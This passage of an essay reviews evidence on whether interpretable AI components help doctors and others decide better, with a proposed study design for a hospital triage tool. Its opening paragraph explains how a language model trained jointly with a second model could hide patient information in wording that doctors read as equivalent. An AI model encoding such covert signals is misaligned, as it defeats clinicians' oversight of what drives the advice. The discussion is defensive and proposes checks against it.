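The text can still leak, for the same reason that a number can. Suppose the first model writes "marked opacity" for patients from intensive care and "clear opacity" for everyone else. A doctor would read both as "present", but the second model could learn to treat them differently. Two possible wordings for each of ten sentences are enough to distinguish 1,024 groups of patients. The risk is greatest if developers train the two models together to give accurate advice, because the training rewards any wording that makes the advice more accurate.

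The hospital could leave less room for such signals by using a typed decision model, in which the language model only answers yes or no and the doctors' own score determines the advice. A "yes" to opacity could still be based on the ward, so radiologists would have to check the answers for intensive care patients separately from those for other patients.

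## Whether people decide better with readable components

Even if the hospital has dealt with these problems, so that the score alone determines the tool's advice and every finding means what its name suggests, a doctor still has to decide whether to follow the advice. The readable score helps her patients at that point only if she decides better with it than with a black box.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

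Researchers can ask people whether they like a system, test whether they understand it, count how many of its mistakes they catch, or measure how good their decisions are. A doctor might like the hospital's score and predict its total correctly for every patient, yet still send home someone whose X-ray the network misread.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
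| Liking | Agreement with statements such as "I trust this system" | Whether the system deserves the trust |
| Understanding | How closely people can guess the system's output | Whether they use what they know |
| Catching mistakes | Share of wrong outputs that people overrule | How many right outputs they also overrule |
| Deciding | Share of final decisions that are right | Which part of the system helped |

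Many studies measure only whether people like the explanations they are given. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, users of a tool that suggests goodwill payments for a car maker agreed that its explanations increased their trust and would help them finish faster. Their beliefs about their speed may differ from how fast they worked. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a survey on a readable model of radiotherapy risk. Participants compared the model's raw rules with a chart and a list of factors, and rated how useful and clear each seemed.

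Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises research finding that explanations can make people more confident in a system's output without making their judgements more accurate. The benefit depends largely on whether an explanation lets people check that the output is correct.

### When people can see the weights

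*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from the presentation.

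In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-input black box reported in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. All the groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

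In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards the model's prediction, a measure called the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice was about the same for the two-input model with visible weights as for the eight-input black box. This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's predictions for the overpriced apartments.

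Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that pricing the apartments first had made people look at them properly. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the odd combination. Visible weights again made people correct the price less if they hadn't seen the message, but made no significant difference if they had.

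The hospital could use both remedies by having its doctors record their own judgement before seeing the score and having the tool flag patients unlike those in the records. But the evidence comes from members of the public who were paid a flat fee to price apartments, and doctors may be better at noticing an unusual patient.

These experiments also tested only what people notice while making a series of quick decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves used the model's large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments it would overprice. Specialists likewise found the asthma rule by studying a model before anyone used it. Visible weights can therefore help people who inspect a model, even if they distract people who use it.

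### When people learn what the numbers mean

Broniatowski would expect a doctor to gain more from knowing what a score means than from seeing its weights. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) looked for signs that people experience these two kinds of information differently. They asked people to test software that builds predictive models automatically, then rate dozens of statements about it. Of 86 recruits, 43 completed at least one test.

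The statements fell into two groups based on how people answered them, one containing statements such as "The system's results make sense to me" and the other containing statements about how the system made its predictions. The correlation between the groups was only 0.33, which fits Broniatowski's distinction between interpretation and explanation. Among the 38 people who completed a questionnaire on personal traits, those who did better on tests of numeracy and of resisting intuitive wrong answers found the results easier to interpret. No trait significantly predicted how well people felt they could explain the system. The sample was small, and the study did not measure decisions.

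Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, came closer to doing so. They recruited online workers to use Information Tracer, a tool that helps people spot coordinated misinformation campaigns, and analysed the answers of 205. Each participant saw one of three links to articles containing Covid-19 misinformation and judged whether someone was spreading the article through a coordinated campaign.

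The tool gave three main clues: how many social media platforms the link had spread to, how many tweets the average user had posted about it, and what share of the tweets came from the most active 10% of users. Everyone read a tutorial on how the tool calculates these numbers. A randomly chosen group also read "The Bottom Line", which gave the gist of each number. For example, it explained that spreading to many platforms might indicate a campaign, because using more platforms lets the organisers reach more people.

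Participants rated eight statements about the link, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −3 (certainly not a campaign) to +3 (certainly a campaign). The averages below were calculated from the published regression.

| Link, according to the tool's numbers | Numbers only | Numbers and gist |
|---|---|---|
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 |
| Possibly coordinated | 0.01 | 0.44 |
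| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The gist widened the gap in ratings between the uncoordinated link and the definitely coordinated one from about 1 point to 2. Its effect differed significantly between links (p = 0.03), as Gleaves and Broniatowski had predicted. It had no significant overall effect (p = 0.55), unsurprisingly, since it lowered one rating and raised the others. But the change was not significant for any single link, and people who saw only the numbers could already distinguish the uncoordinated link from the other two.

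The gist did not significantly change how interpretable or explainable people found the tool. People who rated it as more interpretable distinguished the links better, but the researchers added that analysis after seeing the other results, and it cannot show which caused which. People who claimed more experience with data science tended to score lower on numeracy and to make more mistakes when copying the tool's numbers.

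There are two reasons for caution about the main result. The gist tutorial explained how to use the numbers to judge a link, while the numbers tutorial did not, so people may have benefited from the extra guidance rather than from the gist form. Adding a third group with an exact rule, such as "treat a score above 1 as a warning", would separate these explanations. The researchers also based the right answers on the tool's own numbers, so the study shows that more people drew the intended conclusion, but not whether they got better at finding real campaigns.

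### People and AI together

A doctor with a tool may decide better than she would alone but worse than the tool would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the comparison with people alone matters more.

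The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations below the AI when the AI was better. One team used the same design for three tasks, and two of them show this contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

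Explanations made no significant difference to the results. The researchers were more interested in having people and AI each do the part of the work they are better at, but only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. The average result of those three was positive but far from conclusive.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine newer experiments in which people used generative AI. By 26 October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the minority of results that included a score for the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

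In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations and when they divided the work with it. Online crowdworkers gained less than other participants, so experiments on them may understate how much a tool could help doctors. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review.

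Neither analysis isolates the effect of a readable component. An "explanation" in these experiments could be a heat map or a paragraph of text about an opaque model. The 2026 analysis excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, which are the readable systems Rudin recommends.

### Studies with professionals

Some of the best evidence on experts comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network on features that dermatologists had marked in images of moles and melanomas. The network gives a diagnosis and names the features it detected. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 clinicians diagnosed 15 images alone, then the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Trust and confidence are measures of liking rather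 than of decision quality. Because clinicians saw the explanation only on their third viewing of each image, any gain from it is also hard to separate from the effect of repeated viewing.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with an ordinary AI system. Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists looked more closely at the image when they disagreed with the AI, so some of them were probably checking its answer.

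The type of explanation a system gives affects which mistakes experts can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about an AI system that uses scans to judge how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual tumours and find local mistakes, but not judge how the system had combined those tumours into a stage. They most trusted another type, which followed clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use. A radiologist who sees only one of these explanations could miss a fault in the part of the system it doesn't cover.

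### When people correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck lets people correct a finding and get a new answer, as well as read an explanation. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a working model of this kind to 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. Each clinician diagnosed 10 images and could use sliders to adjust 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right on 70% of the images.

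Seven of the clinicians made 93 adjustments. Most of these improved the accuracy of the concepts or left it unchanged, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, and the model's diagnostic accuracy did not improve. Clinicians who adjusted concepts were right in 78.6% of cases, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The study had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped the clinicians.

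The result was probably disappointing partly because the model's second step was a small neural network. The clinicians could see and change the concepts but could not see how much each one affected the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than people did. A points score would at least have shown the clinicians which corrections could change the diagnosis.

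The researchers also tested 104 people, mostly university staff and students, on the card game blackjack. The model recognised the cards and suggested a move. The right move was the one given by a strategy guide. With an accurate model, people who saw its concepts as well as its suggestion chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall improvement was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

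Being able to correct the concepts added no significant benefit, and fewer than half of the people who could correct them tried it. In one group with the less accurate model, people who made corrections were right 84.3% of the time, and the rest were right 75.7% of the time. But people chose whether to make corrections, so the better players may have been more likely to make them.

Corrections can make the findings worse. Suppose people changed the hospital network's findings at the rates Bogani and colleagues measured for sparrows (33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones), and 10% of the findings were wrong. Among 1,000 findings, they would fix 33 of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly change 45 of the 900 right ones. Corrections would improve the findings only if more than about 13% were initially wrong. At the rates for fraudulent emails (22% and 9%), this threshold would be about 29%.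 Doctors may well be more careful, but a hospital should measure both rates before letting them edit findings freely.

Tests with simulated corrections miss this problem because the corrections come from correct labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* and *Caption Bottleneck Models* both call such a test "human intervention". In the simulated "human-in-the-loop" test in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program, rather than a person, weakens concepts that contributed to a wrong answer and measures how quickly the model loses confidence in that answer. These tests show how a model responds to a good correction, but not whether anyone would make it. *ReCAP* (2026) reports that a correct diagnosis can come with an unreliable explanation, but leaves testing with clinicians to future work.

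### A study that would test a whole pipeline

None of these experiments compares a black box, a readable model and a complete grey-box pipeline on the same task. The hospital could run such a study by having doctors assess the records of past patients. Specialists who know what happened to each patient would first agree on which patients had needed a bed. Researchers would then randomly assign each doctor to one of four groups: no tool, a black box, the doctors' score with a radiologist's findings, or the same score with the network's findings. Doctors in the last group could correct a finding and see the new total.

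Every doctor would see the patient's X-ray and chart. The researchers would fix the advice for each patient in advance and have all three tools give it, so that only the presentation differed. They would also plant mistakes in particular components.

| Planted mistake | With the black box | With the readable model | With the grey-box pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old scar counts as fluid | Doctors see only wrong advice | The radiologist's report says "fluid" | The network's finding says "fluid", and doctors can change it |
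| Asthma subtracts a point instead of adding one | Doctors see only wrong advice | The wrong points are visible | The wrong points are visible |
| The tool ignores a serious illness noted in the chart | Doctors see only wrong advice | The illness is missing from the score | The illness is missing from the score |

To measure all four outcomes, the researchers could ask doctors whether they would use the tool again, have them predict its advice for new patients, and record which advice they overruled and how many patients they decided correctly. Counting only the planted mistakes that doctors caught would favor those who overrule the tool indiscriminately. Suppose the tool is wrong about 8 of 40 patients, so a doctor who always follows it is right about 32. A doctor who overrules 6 of the mistakes and 2 pieces of good advice is right about 36, while one who overrules all 8 mistakes and 12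 pieces of good advice is right about only 28.

The study would need far more than 12 clinicians. Suppose each clinician judges 40 patients, about 80% of decisions are right, and clinicians' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups would require about 48 clinicians per group, or 192 across four groups. Measuring how well clinicians catch each kind of mistake would require more, because each clinician sees only a few examples of each kind.

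Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The hospital could likewise put most of the planted mistakes near the end. It could also set a realistic time limit so that doctors could not check every finding, much as Skirzyński and colleagues limit the number of corrections in their simulations.

This study would show which faults doctors can be expected to catch. If they noticed false reports of fluid but missed the reversed points for asthma, the hospital would need specialists to check the score before anyone used it. Because the advice is fixed, the study would not show which tool is most accurate. That would require a second stage with the real tools, each making its own mistakes.
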